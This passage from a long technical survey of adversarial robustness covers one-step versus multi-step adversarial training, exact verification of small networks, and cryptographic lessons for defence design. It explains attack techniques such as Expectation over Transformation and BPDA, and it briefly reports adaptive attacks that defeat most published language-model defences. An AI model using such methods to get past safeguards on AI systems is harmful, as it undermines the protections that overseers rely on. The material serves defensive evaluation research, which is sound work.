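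The collapse was less abrupt at a finer scale. The attack directions began to diverge 200–300 batches before PGD-10 accuracy fell. Images with a small margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class tended to fail first, which agrees with the experiments on low-confidence images. A slightly stronger test would have missed the problem, because accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while PGD-10 attacks were succeeding.

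The evidence is harder to reconcile with the outlier explanation. When Pan restored the 20% of the network's parts that had changed most to their healthy values, PGD-10 accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. The damage therefore appears widespread. However, the experiments used different values of ε, and a few extreme weights could still lie in many parts of the network.

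### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan's remedy measures PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images after every epoch. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, training replaces the current weights with their moving average and continues from there. The threshold is based on earlier runs, in which accuracy never dropped by more than 6.5 points during healthy training but dropped by at least 9.6 in the first abnormal epoch of every observed collapse. In one run, a threshold of 8 led to a final robust accuracy of 50.6%, while a threshold of 10 delayed the reset by one epoch and led to a final robust accuracy of 7.9%.

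Pan argues that the method works because random drift cancels out in an average. Delay also plays a part, because the collapse took about 75 batches, and by then the new weights make up less than 4% of the moving average. Delay cannot be the whole explanation, because in 7 of 11 CIFAR-10 collapses from an earlier benchmark, the averaged network never collapsed during the 100 epochs of training.

The reset does not rescue plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too. It does work with a more complex one-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. Two of four runs with this method collapsed without resets and none of four collapsed with them, but only one of the latter four ever needed a reset, so the comparison is weaker evidence for the reset than it seems. Pan notes that four successes out of four are compatible with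 a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The better evidence is the single run that survived or collapsed depending on the threshold. In a control, a reset at a fixed epoch also rescued that run.

### One-step and multi-step training compared

Several one-step methods do produce robust networks. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) used more than twenty methods to train the same architecture for 100 epochs without extra data. They tested the resulting networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that is the standard robustness test for image classifiers. The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, averaged over three runs.

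| Training method | Main addition to the attack or loss | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | None | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 min |
| FGSM-RS | Random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | Stronger random noise | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | Penalty on gradient disagreement | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 min |
| LIET | Removal of label information | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 min |
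| NuAT | Penalty on output differences | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 min |
| PGD | Multi-step attack | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | Multi-step attack | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 min |

The last row, PGD training with weight averaging, is the right comparison because the benchmark also uses weight averaging with the one-step methods. LIET and NuAT are about half a point behind it and take roughly 40% of the time. They seem almost six points better than plain PGD training, but that baseline doesn't use averaging. Pan's reset method nearly matches PGD training with averaging, at 50.45% compared with 50.49%, and takes about half the time.

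These averages hide some collapses. The benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images, so plain FGSM can score 37.3% with a network saved before it collapsed. A regularisation method called ELLE averaged 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25.3 points, consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%. The ranking of methods also depends on the test attack. LIET beats averaged PGD training by 56.0% to 54.2% under 50-step PGD, but the order reverses under AutoAttack.

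Results on harder datasets are mixed. On CIFAR-100 (100 classes), LIET comes within 0.3 points of averaged PGD training, but its clean accuracy is seven points lower. On Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes), both reach about 20%. NuAT drops to 14.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 26.9% for averaged PGD training, and to 10.2% on Tiny-ImageNet. Pan fixed this type of method by reducing the weight of one penalty, and reports beating averaged PGD training by 0.25 and 0.7 points on the two datasets. However, Pan tuned the penalties for each dataset and took the competing figures from the benchmark without retraining, so these small margins do not establish an advantage.

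### Conditions under which the repairs fail

Some of the repairs fail when the perturbation set is larger. In the backdoor paper, Zhao and colleagues found that random-start FGSM and GradAlign both ended training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255 with 0% accuracy under PGD, in all three runs of each. NuAT remained stable, so not every one-step method fails at this ε.

A change of dataset can have the same effect. Teymourian and colleagues used PathMNIST, a set of small medical images of tissue, with ε at 8/255. N-FGSM and a method that suppresses abnormal adversarial examples both reached 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. A search over settings either found none that performed well on PathMNIST or found some that did but performed considerably worse on datasets such as CIFAR-10.

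Their own method, SORA, reached 35.5%. It adjusts the step size to the curvature of the loss. If g is the gradient where the attack starts, p its signs and g′ the gradient at the perturbed image, the step size is

α* = α₀ / (1 − r), where r = p·g′ / ‖g‖₁

Here α₀ is a constant and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. When the gradient hardly changes along the step, r is close to 1 and the formula gives a large step, which SORA limits to 2ε. When the gradient reverses, the step is shorter. In the sine example, r is −1 for a full step from δ = 0, so with α₀ = 1 the formula gives a step of 0.5, which lands exactly on the maximum.

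This information takes almost no extra computation, because the backward pass that updates the weights can also supply g′. SORA uses a running average of r from earlier batches and draws each pixel's step at random between 0 and α*. On CIFAR-10 it almost always used the largest allowed step, so the adjustment hardly mattered. The step size kept changing on PathMNIST, where removing the adjustment lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.6% to 17.2%.

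### Whether the repairs refute the principle

The argument for a strong attack requires only that the attack find a loss close to the worst case. The benchmark would refute a requirement for many steps, at least for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. One step can be enough if the loss is nearly linear inside the box, and most of the repairs either keep the loss nearly linear or adapt the step when it is not. The measurements in Pan's paper support this reading. While FGSM training was working, its attack pointed in nearly the same direction as PGD, and robustness disappeared once the directions diverged. The successful one-step methods therefore meet the same requirement with less computation.

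One-step methods are also less reliable. A multi-step attack can follow a curved loss, but a one-step method needs a penalty, a noise level or a step-size rule to prevent the curvature or allow for it. Settings that work on one dataset may fail on another. These methods also still rely on strong attacks for some decisions. The benchmark uses PGD-10 to choose which checkpoint to keep, and Pan's method uses it to decide when to reset the weights.

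## How close to the worst case do attack searches come, and how close is enough?

Nobody can compute the true worst-case loss for a network of practical size. Researchers therefore judge an attack indirectly, by checking whether further searches or different attacks find a higher loss. On very small networks, they can also compute the exact worst case and measure how far the attack fell short of it.

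### Searches from many starting points

Earlier researchers had concluded that the inner maximisation was intractable and replaced the loss with a linear approximation, which leads to FGSM. PGD can stop at a local maximum, so its result may depend on where it starts. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD 20 times on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, starting each run from a random point in the box. For each image, the loss levelled off after a few steps and ended at similar values in every run, especially on CIFAR-10.

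They then took five images from each dataset and started PGD from 100,000 random points around each one. For each image, the final losses formed a narrow distribution without outliers. This was true for ordinary and adversarially trained networks, although the losses were much lower after adversarial training.

The maxima were typically about as far apart as two random points in the box, and the angles between them were close to 90°. On the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. PGD therefore finds a different perturbation on each run, but they all raise the loss by about the same amount.

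However, five images are a small sample. If 3% of images had a much higher maximum that PGD usually misses, a random sample of five would contain none of them about 86% of the time. Random starts also cover very little of a box with 3,072 dimensions. If PGD reached the higher maximum only when 20 particular colour values all started in the upper half of their range, the starts that work would make up about one millionth of the box, and 100,000 random starts would miss all of them about 91% of the time.

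### The first-order conjecture

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from these experiments that no first-order attack will find significantly better local maxima than PGD. A network that resists PGD should then resist every first-order attack. They compared limiting the attacker to first-order methods with the assumption in cryptography that an attacker has limited computing time. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher losses could exist, but argued that first-order methods would have difficulty finding them.

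Their own tests show that the effort put into PGD still matters. These are the accuracies of their adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3:

| | One run per image | 20 runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

With 40 steps, about 280 of the 10,000 test images resist a single run of the attack but are misclassified in at least one of 20 runs. The losses could still be narrowly distributed, because a small difference in loss decides the outcome for an image close to the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, going from 7 steps to 20 lowered accuracy by about four points, to 45.8%. Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD on a different loss function, devised by Carlini and Wagner. This attack did no better than ordinary PGD, leaving accuracy at 94.0% on MNIST and 46.8% on CIFAR-10.

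Later first-order attacks did do better. For *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained more than 150 robust networks and tested them with three first-order attacks. The first two were versions of APGD from AutoAttack, each with 100 steps and five restarts. The third was MultiTargeted, which attacks each wrong class with 200 steps and ten restarts. A network trained with ordinary PGD adversarial training was 53.9% accurate under 40-step PGD and 50.8% accurate under the combined attacks. The best network trained without extra data lost only about one point, from 58.2% to 57.1%.

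The gap was much larger for a network trained with MART, a method whose loss treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones. Its accuracy was 71.1% under 20-step PGD but 60.6% under the combined attacks. Resistance to PGD therefore does not guarantee resistance to other first-order attacks. The conjecture concerns the height of the loss, so these results do not strictly refute it. Some of the newer attacks maximise a margin instead of the cross-entropy, and an attack can cause an error without reaching a higher cross-entropy, as the dog and cat example showed.

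### Exact answers on small networks

Given enough time, a complete verifier either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues used a complete verifier called Reluplex to measure how much larger a gradient attack's perturbations were than the smallest that would fool the network. Reluplex decides whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance of an image, so they ran it at different distances to narrow down the smallest perturbation. This was feasible only for an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units.

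One study looked for the smallest change that would turn each of ten images into each of the nine wrong digits. It tested the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which uses gradients to search for the smallest successful perturbation, whereas PGD searches for the highest loss within a fixed box. On the ordinarily trained network, the largest change CW made to any pixel averaged 0.042, compared with a proven minimum of 0.038. On a copy trained with PGD, the figures were 0.211 and 0.193. The average gap was about 12% on both networks, counting only the searches that the verifier Reluplex finished, which were 38 of 90 on the first network and 81 of 90 on the second.

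The equal gaps are evidence against gradient masking, since an attack should fall further short on a network with masked gradients. In the 35 cases that Reluplex finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimum distance to an adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Because these minimums are proven, no future attack can undo that improvement. In seven of the 35 cases, however, the nearest adversarial example moved closer.

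Carlini and colleagues read these results as support for the first-order conjecture, but they also found many cases in which the true minimum perturbation was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack found. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent first moved away from the best solution and then stopped at a worse one. A small push towards the best solution let the attack reach it, but random steps did not help much. So isolated solutions of the kind that Mądry and colleagues could not rule out exist, at least on this network.

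Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, verified larger networks and compared the exact results with PGD. They translated each network into linear constraints and yes-or-no variables. For a ReLU whose input x lies between l (below zero) and u (above zero), the output y satisfies:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l·(1 − a), with a = 0 or 1

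The constraints force y = x when a is 1 and y = 0 when a is 0. The solver may have to try both values, which makes the problem hard when there are many units. But if x keeps the same sign throughout the box, the unit doesn't need the variable a. In one network with 4,804 ReLUs, only about 121 per image remained undecided.

For five MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues determined the exact share of test images that an attacker can make the network misclassify, including those it gets wrong without an attack. The last column gives the best upper bound on this share that earlier methods had proved.

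| Training method | ε | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact worst case | Earlier upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.1 | 4.0% | 9.0% | 9.7% | 15.4% |
| Upper bound | 0.1 | 1.9% | 4.1% | 4.4% | 5.8% |
| Upper bound | 0.2 | 4.2% | 9.5% | 10.7% | 17.5% |
| Upper bound | 0.3 | 11.4% | 22.7% | 25.8% | 35.0% |
| Upper bound | 0.4 | 26.1% | 39.2% | 49.0% | 62.5% |

PGD misses between 0.3 and 9.8 percentage points of the worst-case error. The misses look larger as a share of the images that a network classifies correctly but an attack can make it misclassify. PGD fails on about 11% of these images for the bound-trained network at ε = 0.1, and on about 43% at ε = 0.4. It fails on about 12% for the PGD-trained network, which had some margin for error because Tjeng and colleagues trained it at ε = 0.15 and tested it at 0.1.

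The images that PGD misses are mostly those whose nearest adversarial example is close to the edge of the box. PGD finds an adversarial example only if it starts in a region from which the gradients lead to one. Such regions probably fill a large part of the box when the smallest successful perturbation is much smaller than ε, but they may be tiny when it is only just below ε. Tjeng and colleagues point out that one could exploit this by pushing as many adversarial examples as possible close to the edge, which would make a network look robust under PGD when it is not.

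Adversarial training might do some of this unintentionally, since it removes the examples that the attack finds and leaves those it misses. The evidence is limited because four of the five networks in the table were not trained on attacks. For a PGD-trained convolutional network at ε = 0.1, the solver ran out of time on some images and could only show that the worst-case error was between 4.2% and 7.2%. PGD found an error of 4.1%, which is 0.1 to 3.1 percentage points below the worst case.

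### Training on a proven upper bound

An exact verifier is too slow to replace PGD in training. The solver took 3.7 seconds per image to verify the PGD-trained network in the table, which has only 400 hidden units. At that speed, one pass through the 60,000 MNIST training images would take about two and a half days. The convolutional network took 136 seconds per image, so one pass would take about three months.

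Certified training means training on an upper bound, such as the interval bound described earlier. The bound-trained networks in the table used a tighter bound, which comes from letting a take any value between 0 and 1 in the verifier's constraints. The problem then becomes a linear program, which a computer can solve without trying both cases for each unit. But the relaxed constraints also allow outputs that the network can never produce. If l = −1, u = 1 and x = 0, the true output is 0, but with a = 0.5 the constraints allow any y up to 0.5.

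The linear program has a companion problem, called its dual, and any valid solution of the dual gives an upper bound on the original maximum. Training can therefore use a dual solution that is quick to compute instead of solving the linear program.

Certified training lowers accuracy, but only slightly on MNIST when ε is small. Tjeng and colleagues tested the same convolutional architecture with certified training and with PGD training at ε = 0.1. Without an attack, the error was 1.9% after certified training and 1.0% after PGD training. The worst-case error was 4.4% for the certified network and between 4.2% and 7.2% for the PGD-trained one. Verification took 3.5 seconds per image for the certified network and 136 seconds for the PGD-trained one.

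The loss of accuracy from certified training rises quickly with ε. At ε = 0.3, the certified network in the table misclassified 11.4% of clean MNIST images, compared with 1.2% for the larger PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a certified network with more than 100,000 ReLUs reached a clean accuracy of 27.1% and a proven robust accuracy of 22.4%. The wide PGD-trained network reached a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8%, although the robust figure comes from an attack and is not proven. This network would still be well ahead if PGD had overstated its robust accuracy by ten points, as it did for the MART network. The architectures differ, so these comparisons give only a rough idea of the loss. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues still considered certified methods less robust than adversarial training.

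One reason for this drawback is that a certified network must resist every perturbation and also be simple enough for a loose bound to prove that it does. At ε = 0.4, the earlier upper bound in the table is 13.5 points above the exact error, which is a larger gap than the one between PGD and the exact error. Training on that bound therefore penalises the network for many errors that no attacker could cause.

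### The cost and benefit of more attack steps

If training has to rely on attacks, the next question is how many steps they need. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the computation in one training iteration with a ten-step attack, using a forward pass through the network as the unit. An ordinary training iteration costs about 3 units, of which the forward pass takes 1 and the backward pass 2. The adversarial version costs 27:

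- Each attack step takes a forward pass and a backward pass. The backward pass costs only 1 unit here because the attack needs the gradient for the image but not for the weights. Ten steps cost 20 units.
- A forward pass on the clean image, which this version of the attack needs for comparison, costs 1 unit.
- The parameter update costs 6 units, twice the usual amount, because the loss depends on the network's outputs for both the clean and the perturbed image.

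TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs on clean and perturbed images, takes about nine times as much computation per iteration as ordinary training. By the same reasoning, plain PGD training with K steps takes 2K + 3 units of computation, or about 7.7 times as much as ordinary training when K is 10.

Gowal and colleagues varied the number of steps for a network with 36 million parameters on CIFAR-10, at ε = 8/255. The table shows their results under the combined attacks, with and without 500,000 extra training images. The last column shows the amount of computation, based on the formula above.

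| Steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy, extra images | Cost relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.31% | 33.48% | 41.79% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 87.84% | 47.75% | 53.93% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 87.98% | 47.91% | 55.49% | 3.7 |
| 8 | 86.32% | 50.05% | 57.93% | 6.3 |
| 10 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 58.41% | 7.7 |
| 16 | 85.90% | 51.31% | 58.87% | 11.7 |

Stronger attacks produced more robust networks, but with diminishing returns. The paper's text reports a gain of 2.59 points from 4 to 8 steps, although the figures in its table differ by 2.14. Going from 8 to 10 steps added 0.75 points, and going from 10 to 16 added 0.51 while increasing computation by about half. Ten repetitions of the ten-step setting had a standard deviation of 0.23 points, so the final gain is not much larger than the variation between runs, but a similar gain appeared with the extra images.

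These rows differ in how far the attack can move each colour value, as well as in the number of steps. With 1, 2 or 4 steps, it can move each value by at most 1.25ε in total, so it cannot cross a box 2ε wide. With 8 steps it can move each value by up to 1.8ε, and with 10 steps by up to 2.2ε. Some of the gain between 4 and 10 steps may therefore come from the greater reach.

An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained CIFAR-10 networks using attacks with 10 to 40 steps of size ε/6 and found that the number of steps made almost no difference to robustness. They noted that 12 such steps are enough to reach the surface of the box from any starting point.

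Restarts make a test attack stronger, but they are a poor use of computation in training. Mądry and colleagues did not use several restarts per batch because training attacks each image many times anyway, each time from a new starting point. Over 200 epochs, each image is attacked 200 times, although the network changes slightly between attacks.

Other changes can improve robustness more cheaply than extra steps. Gowal and colleagues gained 1.41 points by averaging the weights over the course of training. They also gained 1.01 points by training at ε = 9.6/255 while still testing at 8/255, although clean accuracy was about one point lower. They regard the larger box as a way to trade clean accuracy for robustness. It may also help for the reason that Tjeng's results suggest, since perturbations near the edge of the test box lie further inside the training box, where PGD is more likely to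 find them. With the extra images, however, the gain was only 0.36 points. (Whether to spend computation on the attack or on a larger network is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

The loss that the training attack maximises also matters. When Gowal and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the margin in that attack, the resulting network looked slightly better under 40-step PGD, with 54.7% accuracy compared with 53.9%. Under the combined attacks it did worse, with 48.8% compared with 50.8%. They interpret the larger drop as a sign of gradient masking. Other researchers had found that attacks converge faster with the margin, so a loss that improves an attack can still be a poor choice for training.

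### Weaker attacks early in training

Wang and colleagues argue that a strong attack is essential late in training but unnecessary, and possibly harmful, at the beginning. To measure how thoroughly an attack has searched, they proposed the First-Order Stationary Condition (FOSC). If x′ is the perturbed image and g is the gradient of the loss there, then

c(x′) = ε·‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x)·g

This is how much more the loss would rise if the attack moved to the best point in the box and the gradient stayed constant along the way. A value of 0 means that, under this assumption, no move within the box would raise the loss further.

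FOSC measures whether a search has finished, but not whether it found the true maximum. The sine example from the previous section, with loss 1 + sin(πδ) and δ between −1 and 1, shows the difference. FGSM stops at δ = 1, where the slope is −π. Moving back to δ = −1 would raise the loss by 2π if the slope stayed constant, so c is about 6.3, which correctly indicates a poor search. At the true maximum, δ = 0.5, c is 0. But c is also 0 at δ = −1, a local maximum where the loss is 1, half the true maximum.

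On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, perturbed images with lower FOSC values had higher losses and caused more errors. Wang and colleagues tracked FOSC over 120 epochs of training. The values were much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100, so PGD completed its search more easily early in training. They suspected that the network was overfitting to strong adversarial examples early on. To test this, they used FGSM for the first 20 epochs and PGD afterwards. The final network was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout, and PGD searched more thoroughly in the later epochs.

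They turned this into a training schedule. At epoch t, PGD stops working on an image as soon as its FOSC value falls to

cₜ = max(c_max − t·c_max/T′, 0)

Here c_max is the typical value for a weak attack such as FGSM, and T′ is slightly smaller than the total number of epochs. The threshold falls steadily to 0, so the attack is weak at first and reaches full strength by the end. The schedule follows the principle of using a strong attack, except at the start of training.

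The explanation is less certain than the result. FOSC is proportional to the size of the gradient, so low values early in training could reflect small gradients instead of unusually strong attacks. The experiments in the previous section may also explain the result. In them, large perturbations caused the most trouble on images that the network classified with low confidence, as it does most images early in training. But those experiments used one-step attacks, and their remedy was a smaller box, whereas FGSM takes the largest possible step.

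The improvement also needs to be confirmed with stronger attacks. Wang and colleagues compared attack settings by testing with PGD, a year before AutoAttack appeared, and the margin experiment shows that testing with PGD can rank two training methods in the wrong order. Gowal and colleagues tested with stronger attacks and found that training with two attack steps instead of ten raised clean accuracy by about three points and lowered robust accuracy by about the same amount. This is evidence against using a mild attack throughout training. It doesn't show whether a mild attack helps in the first few epochs, because the number of steps stayed fixed during each network's training.

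## What does cryptography teach about designing a defence?

A cipher uses a secret key to turn a readable message into an unreadable one. Cryptographers have no proof that the ciphers in everyday use are secure, just as nobody can compute the worst-case loss of a large network. They trust a cipher after skilled people have spent years failing to break it. Mądry and colleagues drew on this tradition when they defined the first-order adversary, and researchers who later tested other defences followed it more closely.

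### The attacker knows the system

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without harm. By the system he meant the tables, codebooks and machines, which too many people handle for them to stay secret through a campaign. Only the key has to stay secret, and the correspondents can memorise it and change it at will.

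The machine learning equivalent of Kerckhoffs's principle is the white-box setting, in which the attacker has the network's architecture, its weights and a full description of the defence. A neural network has no secret key. The nearest thing is randomness that the defence adds when classifying an image, since the attacker knows how the defence draws the random values but not which values it will draw.

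One defence of this kind resizes each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and pads it with zeros at a random position to 331 pixels. There are 12,528 ways to do this, about as many as there are values of a 14-bit key. Instead of guessing the pattern, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, averaged the gradient over many random draws and followed the average, a technique called Expectation over Transformation. Accuracy fell from 32.8%, the lowest figure in the defence's own evaluation, to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten. The randomness could not act as a key because a perturbation that works for one resizing tends to work for others, whereas a wrong key reveals nothing about a well-encrypted message.

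Kerckhoffs also argued that a cipher must hold for longer than the three or four hours in which an order matters. Some messages stay sensitive beyond that, and an enemy who has found the key can immediately read every later message that uses it. Athalye and colleagues similarly argue that a defence does not increase robustness if it only slows an attack down, for example from one second to ten per adversarial example, and that a limit of a few thousand attack steps is artificial.

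### Breaking ciphers before designing them

Schneier (1998) warns in his "Memo to the Amateur Cipher Designer", published in *Crypto-Gram*, that anyone can create a cipher that they cannot break themselves. The hard part is creating one that nobody else can break after years of analysis. He advises newcomers to start by breaking existing ciphers and publishing the results, and only then to publish their own cipher and show why it resists each major known attack. His team spent over 1,000 hours analysing their cipher Twofish, including simplified versions that they could break, and he attributes its strength to this analysis.

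He also tells of an amateur who kept repairing his cipher each time a cryptographer broke it. Eventually the cryptographer laid out three sealed envelopes, each containing a different attack. He let the amateur read one and told him not to return until he had found the other two.

Several designers of machine learning defences made the mistake Schneier describes. The inventors of stochastic activation pruning, a randomised defence, tested it only against attacks that took a single gradient step. The inventors of random resizing considered an attack over many more patterns but dismissed it as "computationally impossible".

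Mądry and colleagues released their code and challenged others to attack their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Over the following years, the best white-box attacks lowered accuracy to about 88% on MNIST and 44% on CIFAR-10, only one or two points below the figures in the original paper.

### Adaptive attacks on published defences

An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is completely specified, using everything known about it. Only the threat model, such as the limit ε, restricts the attacker. Athalye and colleagues applied such attacks to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. They chose defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof.

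Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for a form of gradient masking that results from the defence's design. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A value of 0.67 gives the same row, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and ordinary PGD has no gradient to follow.

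Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) is an attack that runs the real defence in the forward pass but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Each gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps the errors matter little. BPDA also works on a defence that cleans the image before classifying it. Because the cleaned image is close to the original, the attacker can compute gradients as if the cleaning step left the image unchanged.

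| Defence | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| PGD training | 45.8% | 47% |

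The datasets and perturbation limits differ, so only the two figures within each row are comparable. The two defences whose claims held, PGD training and cascade adversarial training, both train on adversarial examples. Cascade adversarial training makes some of its examples on a previously trained network. Its claimed accuracy was only 16% at ε = 0.015, while PGD training reaches over 70% at the same ε. Adding PixelDefend to a PGD-trained network did not make it more robust.

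Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that an evaluation has gone wrong:

- A one-step attack does better than a multi-step attack.
- An attack without access to the network does better than one with access.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradients do not.
- A larger ε does not lead to more errors.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.

The last sign is conclusive, because an attacker without limits can replace the picture with one of another class. Mądry and colleagues had run all these checks on their own networks.

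Two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from major conferences and circumvented all of them. The original evaluations had usually included some kind of adaptive attack, but the attacks were poorly matched to the defences or their authors had not pursued them far enough.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-Free Attacks* (2020), makes the result depend less on the evaluator's skill. It runs four attacks: two versions of APGD, one attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four, because different attacks may succeed on different images. If two attacks each succeed on 30% of the images with no overlap,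 measured accuracy is 70% under either attack alone but 40% under both.

Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models. All but one had lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of about 44%.

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks, so it cannot adapt to the defence being tested. Anyone can read how it works and design a defence to defeat those attacks, and a defence may also defeat them by accident. AutoAttack is therefore a minimum test, and a new kind of defence still needs to be tested with an attack designed for it.

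In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested adaptive attacks on twelve defences for language models. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of them. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that poor evaluations have slowed progress even on small image perturbations, and that evaluation is harder for language models because the attacker's goals and limits are less clearly defined.

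### How the DES designers prepared for a known attack

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) shows how knowing a strong attack in advance can help designers build a defence. A team at IBM developed it around 1974, and it became a United States standard in 1977. It encrypts 64-bit blocks with a 56-bit key in 16 rounds. In each round, a function f scrambles one half of the block with part of the key. The cipher then combines the result with the other half by XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree.

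The function f contains eight S-boxes, lookup tables that each replace six bits with four. They are the only nonlinear part of DES. Without them, the cipher would be a set of linear equations that an attacker could easily solve for the key.

*Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) describes an attack that breaks an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. For versions with up to 15 rounds, the attack was faster than searching all 2⁵⁶ keys. Biham and Shamir later extended it to the full 16-round cipher.

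Differential cryptanalysis encrypts pairs of messages with a chosen difference and follows how that difference changes from round to round. XORing both inputs with the same key leaves their difference unchanged. For example, if the inputs are 0101 and 0011 and the key bits are 1100, the results are 1001 and 1111, and the difference is 0110 both before and after. The attacker therefore knows the difference entering an S-box without knowing the key. The difference leaving the S-box is uncertain, but some values are more likely than others. For one input difference to the first S-box, a single output difference occurs for 8 of the 32 possible input pairs.

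The attacker guesses a likely difference for every round and encrypts pairs until one appears to follow the whole pattern. That pair then reveals information about the key. The chance that a pair follows the pattern is roughly the product of the probabilities at the active S-boxes, those whose inputs differ.

Coppersmith, a member of IBM's design team, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to resist it. One rule allowed at most 8 of the 32 pairs with a given nonzero input difference to produce the same output difference, so each active S-box multiplies the attacker's chance of success by at most 1/4. Other rules forced many S-boxes to be active.

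The attacker's best remaining pattern activates three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round and none in between. The pattern continues only if all three S-boxes return unchanged outputs although their inputs differ. The designers calculated a bound on the attacker's best probability at each of the eight possible positions for such a group, then arranged the S-boxes to make the largest bound as small as possible. This is a min-max problem of the same form as adversarial training, with the arrangement of S-boxes in place of θ and the attacker's pattern in place of δ. But this inner maximum covers only eight positions and a few unknown bits at each, so the designers could find it exactly by checking every case.

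For the published S-boxes, the best pattern has a probability of

7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192, or about 1 in 234

for every two rounds. Biham and Shamir's improved attack needs the pattern to hold for 12 rounds, or six repetitions, which has a probability of about 1 in 2⁴⁷·². They accordingly estimated that the attack requires 2⁴⁷·² chosen messages, or more than 10¹⁵ bytes. The attacker must also persuade a machine that holds the secret key to encrypt all of them. Coppersmith considers this infeasible and less practical than trying all the keys on one's own computer.

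With DES, IBM only partly followed the advice to publish. The full algorithm was public, but IBM kept the design rules secret after discussions with the National Security Agency, because the rules would have revealed differential cryptanalysis. Many outsiders suspected a hidden weakness.

### The attack they had not prepared for

*Linear Cryptanalysis Method for DES Cipher* (Matsui, 1994) describes a better attack, which looks for equations that relate some bits of the plaintext and ciphertext to some bits of the key. For a perfect cipher, any such equation would hold half the time. If an equation holds more or less often than that, the attacker can collect many messages, count how often the two sides agree, and infer the XOR of the key bits involved.

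The strongest such relation in any DES S-box is in the fifth. One of its input bits equals the XOR of all four output bits for only 12 of the 64 possible inputs, or 19%. This is as useful to the attacker as a relation that holds 81% of the time. To combine the relations from several rounds, Matsui used what he called the piling-up lemma. If n independent equations hold with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, their XOR holds with probability

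p = 1/2 + 2ⁿ⁻¹ · (p₁ − 1/2) · … · (pₙ − 1/2)

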